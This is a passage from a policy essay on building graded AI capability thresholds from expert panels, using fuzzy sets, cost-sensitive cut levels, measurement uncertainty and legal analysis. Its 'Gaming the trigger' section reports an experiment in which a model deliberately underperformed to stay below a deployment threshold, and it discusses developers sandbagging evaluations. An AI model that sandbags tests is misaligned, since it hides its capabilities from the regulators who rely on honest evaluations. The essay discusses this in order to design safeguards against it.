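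The humps can also merge when the raters' borderline zones are wide. In the eight-rater panel, six of the zones cover the gains from 5 to 6 points, four cover almost any gain from 7 to 10, and two cover the gains from 11 to 14. A graph of these counts has no gap between the two groups, so the regulator has to compare individual crossover points to see the split.

### Type-2 fuzzy sets

An ordinary (type-1) fuzzy set gives each gain one degree of membership. Zadeh also proposed type-2 fuzzy sets, which express uncertainty about that degree. In the simplest kind, an interval type-2 set, each gain has a range of degrees, such as 0.25 to 0.75. On a graph, these ranges form a band between a lower and an upper curve.

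The Interval Agreement Approach can produce such a band when raters are unsure where their ranges begin or end. For example, a rater might think that "substantial" starts somewhere between 4 and 8 points and has no upper limit. The most generous version of that range starts at 4, and the strictest starts at 8. The analyst gets the upper curve by applying the counting formula to everyone's most generous ranges, and the lower curve by applying it to everyone's strictest ranges.

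For the eight-rater panel, the upper curve shows the share of raters who don't call a gain clearly insubstantial, and the lower curve shows the share who call it clearly substantial. For a gain of 7 points, these shares are 6/8 and 2/8, so the degree lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The average of the ramps, 0.53, falls inside that range.

A regulator can draw other bands from the same answers, and they give different triggers:

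| Band | Trigger for 0.5 | Trigger for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| From the most generous single rater to the strictest | 4 to 12 | 5.2 to 13.8 |
| The middle four degrees at each gain | 6 to 8 | 7.2 to 9.8 |
| From "not clearly no" to "clearly yes" | 4 to 9 | 8 to 14 |

The band from "not clearly no" to "clearly yes" is the most useful of these for a regulator, because it includes every rater and reflects their hesitation. With a cut level of 0.8, a gain below 8 points falls short even if the regulator counts every rater who didn't clearly say no, and a gain above 14 points reaches the cut level even if it counts only those who clearly said yes. For gains between 8 and 14 points, the regulator could examine the model individually or impose a lighter duty. It could also use one edge of the band in every case. The upper curve gives earlier triggers, which suits a light precaution such as a notice,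 and the lower curve suits a burdensome duty that should apply only when most raters have no doubt.

A general type-2 set also gives each possible degree its own weight. In *Employing zSlices Based General Type-2 Fuzzy Sets to Model Multi Level Agreement*, Wagner and Hagras use these weights to record how many people's curves overlap. An area shared by all the curves has a weight of 1, and an area shared by only half of them has a weight of 0.5. They argue that simpler fuzzy sets cannot represent this information, which is true if each rater already supplies a graded curve. But Wagner and colleagues prefer an ordinary fuzzy set when many people each give one range in a single survey, because it is easier to interpret.

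The three-dimensional version adds little for a regulator. A chart of all the raters' curves shows the same disagreement and is much easier to explain to a developer. It also preserves each rater's set of answers, which the regulator needs for a clause containing "and".

### Giving some raters more weight

Wagner and colleagues weight all experts equally but note that more reliable ones could get more weight. Analysts usually measure reliability by checking experts' past answers. In Roger Cooke's well-known method, experts first answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows, giving ranges instead of single figures. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the true value about as often as they should without being needlessly wide.

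This works for forecasts, such as how many cyber attacks will succeed next year, because someone can later count the successful attacks. But no later observation will show that "substantial" began at 8.3 points. A court might one day interpret the clause, but a ruling on one model would settle very little about the rest of the scale, and the judges might rely on the curve when making it.

A regulator could test raters on related facts, for instance by asking them to predict how two models will perform on tasks they haven't seen. Good predictions would justify giving more weight to a rater's beliefs about the models. They wouldn't show that the rater has a better understanding of "substantial", because someone who knows a great deal about models may still use the word in an unusual way. Giving raters more weight for agreeing with the group would be worse, because raters 7 and 8 would lose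 weight simply for being in the minority.

If raters 7 and 8 counted half as much as the others, the averaged trigger for 0.8 would fall from 10.1 to 9.0 points, equivalent to about four weeks of progress at the frontier. Equal weights are also a choice, but a regulator can defend them without claiming to know whose definition is correct. The regulator can still use the factual test to choose panel members or to identify raters who need a better briefing.

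There are no correct answers against which to score individual raters, but a regulator can test the pooled curve. It can ask a new group of experts to classify pairs of models and check how well the curve predicts their classifications. Researchers have done something similar with words for probability.

### The climate panel's probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives numerical definitions for the probability terms in its reports. "Very likely" means a probability above 90 per cent, "likely" above 66, "unlikely" below 33 and "very unlikely" below 10. Experiments with these terms have measured how closely people follow official definitions.

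Budescu and colleagues recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences containing these words, most of them taken unchanged from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence. One group saw no definitions, and another could open the IPCC's table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one within it.

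Among people who read the sentences without numbers, 53 per cent of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, compared with 41 per cent among those who read them with numbers. A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70 per cent. The typical estimate for "very unlikely" was 33 per cent without numbers and 17 per cent with them, still well above the official limit of 10 per cent.

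Giving participants the table helped much less than putting numbers in the sentence. Excluding the phrase "more likely than not", the share of participants' ranges that lay wholly within the IPCC's rose from 6 per cent with no definitions to 13.5 per cent with the table. A regulator that defines "substantially" in an annex should expect many readers to keep using the word in their own way.

Answers varied widely between participants, but each participant was fairly consistent from one sentence to the next. The differences between people were not consistently linked to age, sex or attitudes to climate change. This suggests that people disagreed mainly because they understood the terms differently, rather than because of carelessness or politics.

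A later study, Budescu, Por and colleagues' *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, covered 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) says that the study collected almost 11,000 valid responses, and that people in every sample took the statements to be closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. According to a news summary, FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27 per cent of people interpreted the words as the IPCC does, and 40 per cent did when they saw the numbers. It also reports that one of the study's authors thought people's opinions influenced their answers, so the evidence on politics is mixed.

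Ho and colleagues tried changing the definitions to fit the readers. Using the worldwide survey's American sample, they built a membership function for each person and each word from three answers: the lowest value, the highest value and the best estimate. They averaged these into one curve per word and put the boundary between two words where their curves crossed. The result was quite different from the IPCC's table:

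| Phrase | IPCC | Averaged membership functions |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% |

They then tested both sets of definitions on people who hadn't helped to build them. In the British sample, 50 per cent of best estimates fell within the new ranges and 27 per cent within the IPCC's; in the Australian sample, 45 and 25 per cent did. The new ranges did better even though these participants had access to the IPCC's table when they answered. A simpler method that set the boundaries using only the best estimates did slightly worse, at 44 and 41 per cent, so the information about where a word starts and stops applying was worth collecting.

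Part of the improvement comes from using wider ranges, which capture more estimates. The new range for "very likely" is two and a half times as wide as the IPCC's. Wider ranges are also less informative, and a scientist who is 95 per cent sure may not want a word that also covers 75 per cent. Still, the experiment shows that a curve built from one group's answers can predict how other groups will use a word better than a committee's definition does. It also shows the limits of such curves, since about half of the new readers' estimates still fell outside the new ranges.

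Budescu recommends that the IPCC set boundaries that follow people's ordinary use of the words and give a numerical range beside the word every time it appears. Numbers help only if readers know what they measure. Dethier (2023) argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the IPCC's likelihoods have no single statistical meaning, because its authors calculate them with two different kinds of statistics. A published degree of 0.7 would have the same problem if some raters had reported a share of lines and others a strength of feeling.

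A developer that knows its model's gain can look up the trigger without interpreting "substantial", so misreadings of this kind wouldn't affect which duties it has, but they matter more for the raters. If the regulator gives raters a definition of "more capable" before they judge the case files, the regulator should print it beside every question and ask them afterwards to explain it in their own words.

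## From the curve to a trigger

The average curve of the invented eight-rater panel gives every gain a degree, but developers still can't tell from the curve what they have to do. The regulator must decide which duties follow from which degrees, and how to treat a model whose gain is uncertain.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts anyone above that value under more scrutiny. A graded threshold can be a series of such rules or a duty that increases as the curve rises.

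### Duties in steps

With three cut levels, the panel's curve gives these triggers:

| Duty (invented) | Cut level | Trigger (gain in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| Pay for outside testing | 0.5 | 6.75 |
| Accept conditions on release | 0.8 | 10.1 |

AI companies already use ladders of this kind. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. It criticises these policies for specifying what developers must do but not who may use the capability. A condition on release could fill that gap, for instance by allowing only vetted customers to use a model's full cyber attack abilities.

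A Joint Research Centre study on safety benchmarks recommends that testing also be tiered. Only models that pass a capability threshold, or that developers intend for high-risk fields, would undergo the most expensive safety tests.

### Duties that grow with the degree

Other duties come in amounts, so they can follow the curve without steps. A regulator might require:

hours of outside testing = 1,000 × degree

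On the panel's curve, a gain of 6.75 points then means 500 hours of testing and a gain of 7.5 means 578. Near that value, an extra tenth of a point adds about nine hours. The degree can also set how often audits happen. If the time between audits is six months divided by the degree, a model with a degree of 1 has an audit every six months and a model with a degree of 0.5 has one every year.

Accident law has moved in this direction. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) recounts that many American jurisdictions used to deny any compensation to injured people who had been even slightly careless. Most now reduce the compensation in proportion to the injured person's share of the fault. Kolber calls a law "smooth" if a gradual change in the facts leads to a gradual change in the outcome, and "bumpy" if a small change sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes has none.

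Some duties, such as sending a notice, can't be scaled to a model's degree. Even where a duty can be scaled, a regulator would probably set a minimum, because ten hours of testing for a model with a degree of 0.01 might not be worth arranging. That minimum creates a small step. Accident law in some jurisdictions has a similar mixture, where injured people recover a proportionate share but only if the other side bears more than half the responsibility.

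The formula also contains a policy choice about how quickly the required testing hours rise with the degree. A model with a degree of 0.5 doesn't necessarily need half as much testing as one with a degree of 1. If the first 200 hours usually uncover most of the serious problems, the required hours should rise steeply at low degrees and then level off.

### Is every cut level a sharp line?

Each trigger is still an exact point on the scale, so critics can object that three cut levels are simply three sharp lines.

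Kolber's defence of smooth laws is that they limit the damage from a badly placed line. If a line is slightly off, the outcome is also only slightly off. That holds for each case, but more cases are affected. Suppose the full set of duties costs €1 million per model, and 20 models have gains spread evenly from 2 to 12 points. The regulator makes a mistake and sets everything half a point too high:

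| Design | Models affected | Error per model | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp line | 1 | €1,000,000 | €1 million |
| Three equal steps | 3 | €333,000 | €1 million |
| Duty that rises evenly from 2 to 12 points | About 20 | €50,000 | About €1 million |

Grading therefore spreads the error across more models without reducing the total. It is an improvement if one large mistake is worse than 20 small ones, which seems likely here. A dangerous model that goes untested could do serious harm, whereas testing each of 20 models 5 per cent less would probably miss little. But if the gains of most models fell within a graded zone and few lay near the sharp line, grading could increase the total error.

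Sharp lines are also easier to apply. Eisenberg's *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* describes many bumpy relationships in criminal law, and Kolber accepts that some are justified. Kolber's example is the American rule that lets police arrest someone without a warrant if they have good reason to suspect a felony. The line between felonies and lesser crimes matches the seriousness of an offence only roughly, but an officer can use it on the spot. An AI regulator has weeks to calculate a degree, so this argument is weaker for capability thresholds.

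Kolber also argues that nobody can draw a meaningful line without knowing its purpose or its consequences. Where "tall" begins in a row of 100 women, for example, depends on whether tall means able to reach a shelf or able to play professional basketball. This is consistent with hiding the cut levels from raters, because the regulator draws the lines and should do so knowing the consequences.

### A cut level from the costs of error

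Decision theory offers a formula for turning consequences into a cutoff. Let p be the probability that a duty is warranted. A false alarm means imposing the duty when it isn't warranted, at a cost of F. A miss means failing to impose it when it is, at a cost of M. The expected costs are:

- (1 − p) × F if the regulator imposes the duty
- p × M if it doesn't

Imposing the duty is the cheaper choice, or equally cheap, when (1 − p) × F is no more than p × M. Rearranging gives the rule:

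impose the duty when p ≥ F / (F + M)

If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The regulator should then act once there is a 20% chance that the duty is warranted, even though it probably isn't. The rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), a paper on automatic classification. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so a regulator doesn't have to express either in euros.

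The cutoff is easy to confuse with the cost ratio. An example in the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has costs of 1 and 5 and sets the cutoff at 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6. On the panel's curve, that error would move the trigger by a quarter of a point.

The formula also gives a reason to doubt the ladder of duties. A cut level of 0.8 for conditions on release implies that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. That could be right if the conditions would keep a useful product off the market. But strict conditions also exist to prevent the worst harms, so as duties get stricter, the harm from a miss may grow as fast as the harm from a false alarm, or faster. In that case, the heaviest duty shouldn't have the highest cut level.

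There is also no official source for these costs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. A regulator would have to choose its own cost ratio and justify it publicly.

### Why the cost rule needs a probability

The derivation works only if p is a probability. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group at the University of Munich, list as a condition of the rule that the true probability is known. A degree is a share of acceptable lines, so it doesn't meet that condition. A degree of 0.2 doesn't mean that skipping the duty will be a mistake in one case out of five. An untested model does the same harm wherever people draw the line for "substantial".

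The degree can sometimes be read as a probability. An epistemicist, who believes the word has one hidden boundary, could treat the panel's lines as evidence of where that boundary lies. A developer might instead want the probability that a court will call the gain substantial. That probability equals the degree if a single judge picks a line as though choosing a rater at random and then one of that rater's acceptable lines.

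Even then, the match depends on how the court decides. Suppose nine judges choose their lines independently in this way and the majority wins. If a gain has a degree of 0.2, the probability that the court calls it substantial is 2 per cent. That probability reaches 20 per cent when the degree is about 0.37. Using that degree moves the trigger on the panel's curve from 4.6 to 5.7 points, a difference of four weeks of progress at the frontier.

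If a regulator reads the degree as a share of lines, it should therefore treat the cut level as a decision about how much of the panel's support a duty needs. Costs can still guide that decision. A cheap precaution needs less support than an expensive one that prevents the same harm, but the formula can't give the exact cut level.

### When the gain is uncertain

Probability does apply to measurement error. Suppose a model has a measured gain of 7.5 points with a standard error of 1.5, and the trigger for outside testing is 6.75. JCGM (2012), an international committee on measurement, gives a formula for such cases in its guide to conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product meets a requirement:

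chance that the true value is above the limit = Φ((measured value − limit) / standard error)

Φ is the share of a normal distribution, or bell curve, that lies below a given number of standard errors. Here, Φ(0.75 / 1.5) = Φ(0.5), or 0.69. In one of the guide's examples, a drinks container must withstand a pressure of 490 kilopascals. A test gives 509.7 with a standard error of 8.6, so the chance that the container meets the requirement is 99 per cent.

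A standard error of 1.5 points is realistic for AI models. A 90 per cent interval is about 3.3 standard errors wide, so Epoch's intervals imply a standard error of about 1.9 points for Claude Fable 5 and 0.7 for GPT-5.1. If their errors are independent, the gain from one to the other has a standard error of about 2.1.

The figure of 0.69 assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the regulator had no strong expectation before the test. The record-setting models discussed earlier gained 2.2 points on average over the previous record. If the regulator had expected a gain of about that size, with a standard deviation of 2 points (a value invented for illustration), its best estimate after the test would be 5.6 points instead of 7.5. The chance that the true gain exceeds 6.75 would fall from 0.69 to 0.17.

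Both calculations are correct given their assumptions. For a legal trigger, it is safer to leave out prior expectations, because including them would make a developer's duties depend on how much other companies' models had improved. The rule should state which calculation the regulator has chosen.

### Safety margins

The simplest approach, comparing the measured gain with the trigger and ignoring the error, can't be a valid decision rule on its own, as UKAS, Britain's accreditation body for laboratories, explains in its guidance *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023). JCGM likewise defines a decision rule as a documented account of how the decision will allow for measurement uncertainty.

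The usual method is a guard band, a safety margin between the legal limit and the measured value at which the regulator acts. With a trigger of 6.75 points and a standard error of 1.5, the margins are:

| The regulator imposes the duty if the chance that the true gain exceeds the trigger is at least | It acts from a measured gain of |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 points |
| 20% | 5.5 points |
| 50% | 6.75 points |
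| 80% | 8.0 points |
| 95% | 9.2 points |

These percentages are probabilities, so the cost rule applies to them. If failing to test a model above the trigger is four times as bad as testing one below it, the regulator should act from 5.5 points. If it has already lowered the cut level because misses are so harmful, it mustn't add a safety margin for the same reason, because that would count the harm twice and lower the trigger again.

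Measurement error also limits how many steps a ladder can usefully have. The triggers for notice and outside testing are 2.1 points apart. A model whose true gain is halfway between them would have a measured gain in that range only 52 per cent of the time. A fourth or fifth step would make the rule look more precise without sorting models more accurately, unless the tests improved first.

### Repeat tests and leaving a tier

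Besides accepting or rejecting an item, JCGM mentions the option of measuring it again. For AI models, a second round of tests makes most sense when the score is close to a trigger, such as between 5.5 and 8.0 points in this example.

Four tests with independent errors would halve the standard error to 0.75. If their average was still 7.5 points, the chance that the true gain exceeds the trigger would rise from 0.69 to 0.84. But some errors affect every test in the same way, such as when a benchmark suits one developer's models. If these shared errors have a standard error of 1 point, four tests raise the chance only to 0.74.

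The rule must also specify which results count. A model with a true gain of 7.5 points has a 31 per cent chance of a measured gain below 6.75 in any one test. If a developer could run three independent tests and submit the lowest result, that chance would rise to 67 per cent. The regulator should therefore require developers to register tests in advance and should average all the results.

A developer subject to a continuing duty, such as regular audits, also needs to know when that duty ends. A model's measured gain can fall after release because Epoch refits its index or because the developer removes a capability. If the same trigger both started and ended the duty, a model with a true gain of exactly 6.75 points would have an even chance of falling above or below it at each new measurement, and its audits could stop and restart several times.

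A lower exit line prevents most of this. Suppose audits start at 6.75 points and end only after two measured gains in a row below 5.25. If measurement errors are independent, the model at 6.75 now has a 2.5 per cent chance of leaving after any two measurements. But audits can then continue after they are no longer justified. A model whose true gain has fallen to 4.5 points has only a 48 per cent chance of leaving after two measurements, so its developer should be able to request a more precise test at its own expense.

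### Several criteria at once

So far, each duty has depended on one number, but the EU AI Act's test for a general-purpose model, "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", covers several abilities. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start from 14 cognitive abilities and select four domains as the most relevant: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

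The authors measure a model's ability in each domain as follows:

1. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much each of more than 16,000 test questions demands of each domain.
2. The model under test answers the questions.
3. For each domain and demand level, the analyst averages the model's results, leaving out questions that demand more of another domain.
4. The model's ability in the domain is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

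Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question. Checking level 5 directly would take around 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. This calibration is still a proposal, and a threshold of 4.0 on their scale doesn't yet correspond to a known share of people.

The next step is to combine the four abilities. The authors compare three kinds of mean, which differ in how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. With invented levels of 5, 5, 5 and 2, they give:

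- arithmetic mean: (5 + 5 + 5 + 2) / 4 = 4.25
- geometric mean: the fourth root of 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 3.98
- harmonic mean: 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/2) = 3.64

With a threshold of 4.0, this model counts as general-purpose only under the arithmetic mean. A pass count instead requires a model to reach the threshold in a minimum number of domains. This model would qualify if the minimum were three of the four domains, but not if it were all four.

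### What the sensitivity test found

Burden and colleagues tried these options on 15 language models and found that the value of the threshold changed the classifications more than the kind of mean did. Their published averages bear this out. The table shows how many of the 15 models reach each threshold:

| Threshold | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
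| 3.75 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.25 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The authors tested thresholds from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Based on their published averages, changing the type of mean doesn't change any model's classification at any of these thresholds.

This is good evidence for ordinary language models, whose abilities tend to be balanced, but it is little evidence for specialised models like the invented one above, for which the choice of mean matters most. The authors recommend the arithmetic mean because it is simple and the choice currently makes almost no difference. A developer of a model with uneven abilities would have good reason to dispute that recommendation.

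The number of passes required had a larger effect. Requiring one more could change the classification of several models with abilities close to the threshold. Burden and colleagues suggest three passes out of four as one possible rule, because even the best models have occasional blind spots. Their test didn't check this rule directly, because it split two of the four domains in half and so counted six scores.

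A regulator that wants a graded version could fit a curve to the combined score or to each domain separately. Separate curves bring back the earlier problem with "and", because the degrees for the parts don't determine the degree for the whole. It would be better to show raters complete profiles, such as 5, 5, 5 and 2, and ask whether such a model competently performs a wide range of tasks. The meaning of that phrase depends partly on how far reasoning can make up for poor comprehension, and averaging the scores would decide this without the raters' judgement.

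### GPT-4o and the line at 4.0

Burden and colleagues say that a threshold of 4.0 captures the models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But their table lists GPT-4o with an arithmetic mean of 3.90, a geometric mean of 3.87 and a harmonic mean of 3.84, all below the threshold. They don't explain the discrepancy, which might come from rounding in a chart or from an error in the text or the table.

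If a law drew a sharp line at 4.0, that discrepancy would decide whether GPT-4o counted as a general-purpose model. Going by the table, GPT-4o would not qualify, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has only 14 billion parameters, would qualify with a mean of 4.13.

Compare a logistic curve with its crossover point at 4.0 and a slope of 3. By the convention described earlier, this puts the outer anchors at 3.0 and 5.0, which are invented values:

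μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(x − 4)))

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Sharp line at 4.0 | Degree on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-90B | 3.63 | Out | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Out | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | In | 0.60 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | In | 0.79 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | In | 0.98 |

Grading shrinks the difference between GPT-4o and the small DeepSeek model from all or nothing to 0.17. With cut levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, both developers would have to notify the regulator, but only DeepSeek would have to arrange outside testing. With the continuous duty, GPT-4o would need about 430 hours of testing and the DeepSeek model about 600. Grading reduces the consequences of a doubtful measurement, but it can't correct the order of the two models if the scale ranks them incorrectly.

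### Gaming the trigger

A developer that knows the threshold at which a duty starts has a reason to stay below it. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reports the objection that the EU's compute threshold may encourage developers to keep models just under it instead of making them safer. Burden and colleagues warn that small changes in performance near their threshold could also be gamed.

Grading reduces the reward for stopping just short of a threshold. Suppose again that the full duties cost €1 million. With a single line at 6.75 points, a developer just above it saves the whole amount by lowering its score by a tenth of a point. With three equal steps, it saves about €333,000. With a duty proportional to the degree on the panel's curve, it saves about €12,500, and few companies would weaken a product for that amount.

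A developer can also sandbag, making its model deliberately underperform on the tests, and still sell it at full strength. If a model with a true gain of 8 points scores only 5, the developer saves €1 million under the single line and €375,000 under the proportional duty. If a model with a true gain of 10 points scores 7, the developer saves nothing under the single line, because the score is still above 6.75, but saves about €260,000 under the proportional duty. The proportional duty therefore reduces the largest savings from sandbagging but gives more developers a reason to sandbag a little.

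A model may also underperform without its developer's involvement. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "sandbagging" to mean a model intentionally hiding its abilities during tests, often to avoid oversight, and warns that this distorts decisions about deployment and governance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of such research, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that instruction, and its written reasoning stated that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat, the experiment shows that a model can try to score below a known threshold, but not how often one would do so unprompted.

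Limiting a model's computing power during tests is a less obvious way to lower its score. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 if the model makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer when it is used. A developer could therefore test a model with little computing power, honestly report a low score, and then sell it with much more. The rule should require tests to give the model at least as much computing power as customers will have.

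Burden and colleagues recommend controlled test environments with restricted access, regular replacement of questions, and reworded versions of the same question. Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose measures against strategic underperformance. As a simple check, a regulator could hold developers to the highest scores they advertise, since developers have a commercial reason to maximize them.

Penalties need to reflect the chance of getting caught. If sandbagging saves €375,000 and the regulator detects one case in four, the fine has to exceed €1.5 million to make sandbagging unprofitable on average.

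## Whether a graded threshold can work as law

A regulator can use cut levels and triggers only if it has the legal power to set them and the courts will enforce them. Lawyers usually approach such questions by distinguishing rules from standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide what speed is allowed before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable.

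*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. In an invented example, a curve costs €2 million to build. Deciding whether a model is "substantially more capable" then costs €20,000 per model with the curve and €120,000 in lawyers' and officials' time without it, so the curve pays for itself after 20 models. Ten developers that each release four models a year would reach that number in six months. A clause that applies to two models a year would take a decade, and the curve would be out of date by then.

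Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how complex it is. A formula with three cut levels is complicated, but it's still a rule if the regulator publishes it in advance. A graded threshold therefore combines a standard with a rule. The statute keeps the words "substantially more capable", and an agency publishes the curve, the cut levels and the resulting triggers.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that policymakers start mostly with high-level principles for AI safety and add specific rules over time, because the risks are poorly understood and regulators have limited expertise. They assume that developers can handle the uncertainty, and accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if developers can't. Their advice is mainly about what developers must do. The case for an early rule on scope is stronger, because even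 a developer that is happy to work out its own safety measures needs to know whether a duty applies to it.

### Can developers know their duties beforehand?

The objection from legal certainty is that developers must be able to find out their duties before they act, and that they can't do so from a curve built from opinions. The first premise is right, and the fines can be large. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

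The second premise is wrong about the curve, because a developer can look up the published triggers, which were 4.6, 6.75 and 10.1 points for the invented eight-rater panel. It is partly right about the measurement, because a developer can't measure a model's gain until it has trained the model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* makes this point about capability thresholds in general, and concludes that they suit duties that apply between training and release better than those during development.

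A developer can still use a forecast to plan. If it expects a gain of 7.5 points, with a standard error of 3, it has an 83 per cent chance of having to notify the regulator, a 60 per cent chance of outside testing, and a 19 per cent chance of conditions on release. With one sharp line at 6.75 points, it would have a 60 per cent chance of all three duties and a 40 per cent chance of none. The steps make the likely burden easier to budget for, even though the gain is just as uncertain.

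A regulator can reduce the remaining uncertainty by fixing the triggers for a model on the day its developer registers the tests, so that a later change to the index can't create a duty retrospectively. It could also promise not to fine a developer that ran the required tests honestly and got a result below the trigger.

### Does a curve make opinion look like measurement?

Critics can argue that the curve consists of opinions, that numbers make opinions look like findings, and that the regulator's policy choices then escape scrutiny. The first two claims are true. The figure of 8.3 points, for example, sounds like a discovery.

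Other thresholds contain opinion too. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) note in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that any speed limit is partly arbitrary, since 66 miles per hour would do about as well as 65, and that governments set limits anyway. However, people understand that a legislature chose the speed limit. With a curve, it's harder to tell which parts reflect the experts' judgement and which the regulator chose.

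Those choices can matter a lot. In the eight-rater example, the pooling method alone could move the trigger for a cut level of 0.8 by 2.7 points. An official who wanted a late trigger could pick the average and present it as a scientific decision.

The regulator can answer this objection only by committing to its methods before it sees the raters' answers and publishing each rater's judgements. It should also describe the cut levels as policy decisions, since no panel of AI experts can determine how much support a duty needs.

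### Could companies capture the panel?

Many of the best-informed raters work for companies that would have to comply, or may soon join one. The field is small. According to the author notes in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, one of its 18 writers and advisers has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California Office of Emergency Services. These moves aren't evidence of bias, but they mean a declaration of interests can go out of date within months.

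If each employer can supply at most three of the 30 raters, as suggested earlier, a single company could change the degree of a given gain by at most 0.1. But companies may share an interest in late triggers, and five companies with three raters each would make up half the panel and could change the degree by up to 0.5. The regulator therefore needs to limit the number of raters from the whole industry as well as from each employer.

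The EU has tried to balance the leadership of one of its advisory bodies. In November 2026, the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). For a rating panel, balanced membership matters more than balanced leadership, because every rater's answers go into the average.

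Companies can also lobby a legislature or an official. When a panel publishes its answers, outsiders can at least check them for a group of unusually high anchors.

### Courts decide yes or no

A court must give a yes-or-no answer on whether a developer broke the law, and "substantially more capable to degree 0.7" doesn't sound like one. The cut level solves most of this problem, because the court only has to decide whether the measured gain reached 6.75 points.

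Low cut levels pose the more serious difficulty. Suppose the statute imposes duties only on models that are substantially more capable, and the agency sets a cut level of 0.2 for the notice. If a model only just meets that level, 80 per cent of the panel's acceptable lines lie above its gain. The agency would be applying the statute to a model that isn't substantially more capable on most acceptable readings of "substantially". A developer could reasonably argue that the agency had extended the law instead of applying it.

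A cut level of 0.5 is easier to defend as a reading of the word, because at least half of the acceptable lines support the duty at that level. Where the penalty is criminal, a higher cut level would fit the tradition of resolving doubts about a statute's meaning in the defendant's favour. An agency that wants duties to start below 0.5 needs a legislature to authorise them expressly, for instance with a clause that requires notice of any model that "may be" substantially more capable. The first step on the ladder of duties in the earlier examples would need this kind of authority.

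### Who decides what the word means?

Judges may also object that the meaning of a statutory word is a legal question, which a survey of AI experts can't settle. This objection became stronger in the United States in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Now an agency's interpretation prevails only if it persuades the court.

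*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with the phrase "small electric motor". In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower were small. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011, a federal court upheld the department's definition because the statute was ambiguous and the definition was reasonable. Today, if a court found that the statute did not give the department power to define the term, it would choose whichever reading was more faithful to the statute.

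A membership function for "small" might have helped the department persuade such a court, but only if the court cared how engineers use the word. The experts on an AI panel may use "substantially" differently from the legislators who voted for the clause. Telling the experts the purpose of the clause, as suggested earlier, reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it.

The objection is much weaker if the legislature explicitly delegates the decision. *Loper Bright* doesn't prevent an agency from defining a term that Congress has told it to define. The statute could define "substantially more capable" as a gain at or above the trigger that the agency sets by a prescribed method. The court would then ask whether the agency followed the method and stayed within its powers, and the panel wouldn't need to prove what the phrase means in ordinary English.

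### What a delegation would need in the United States

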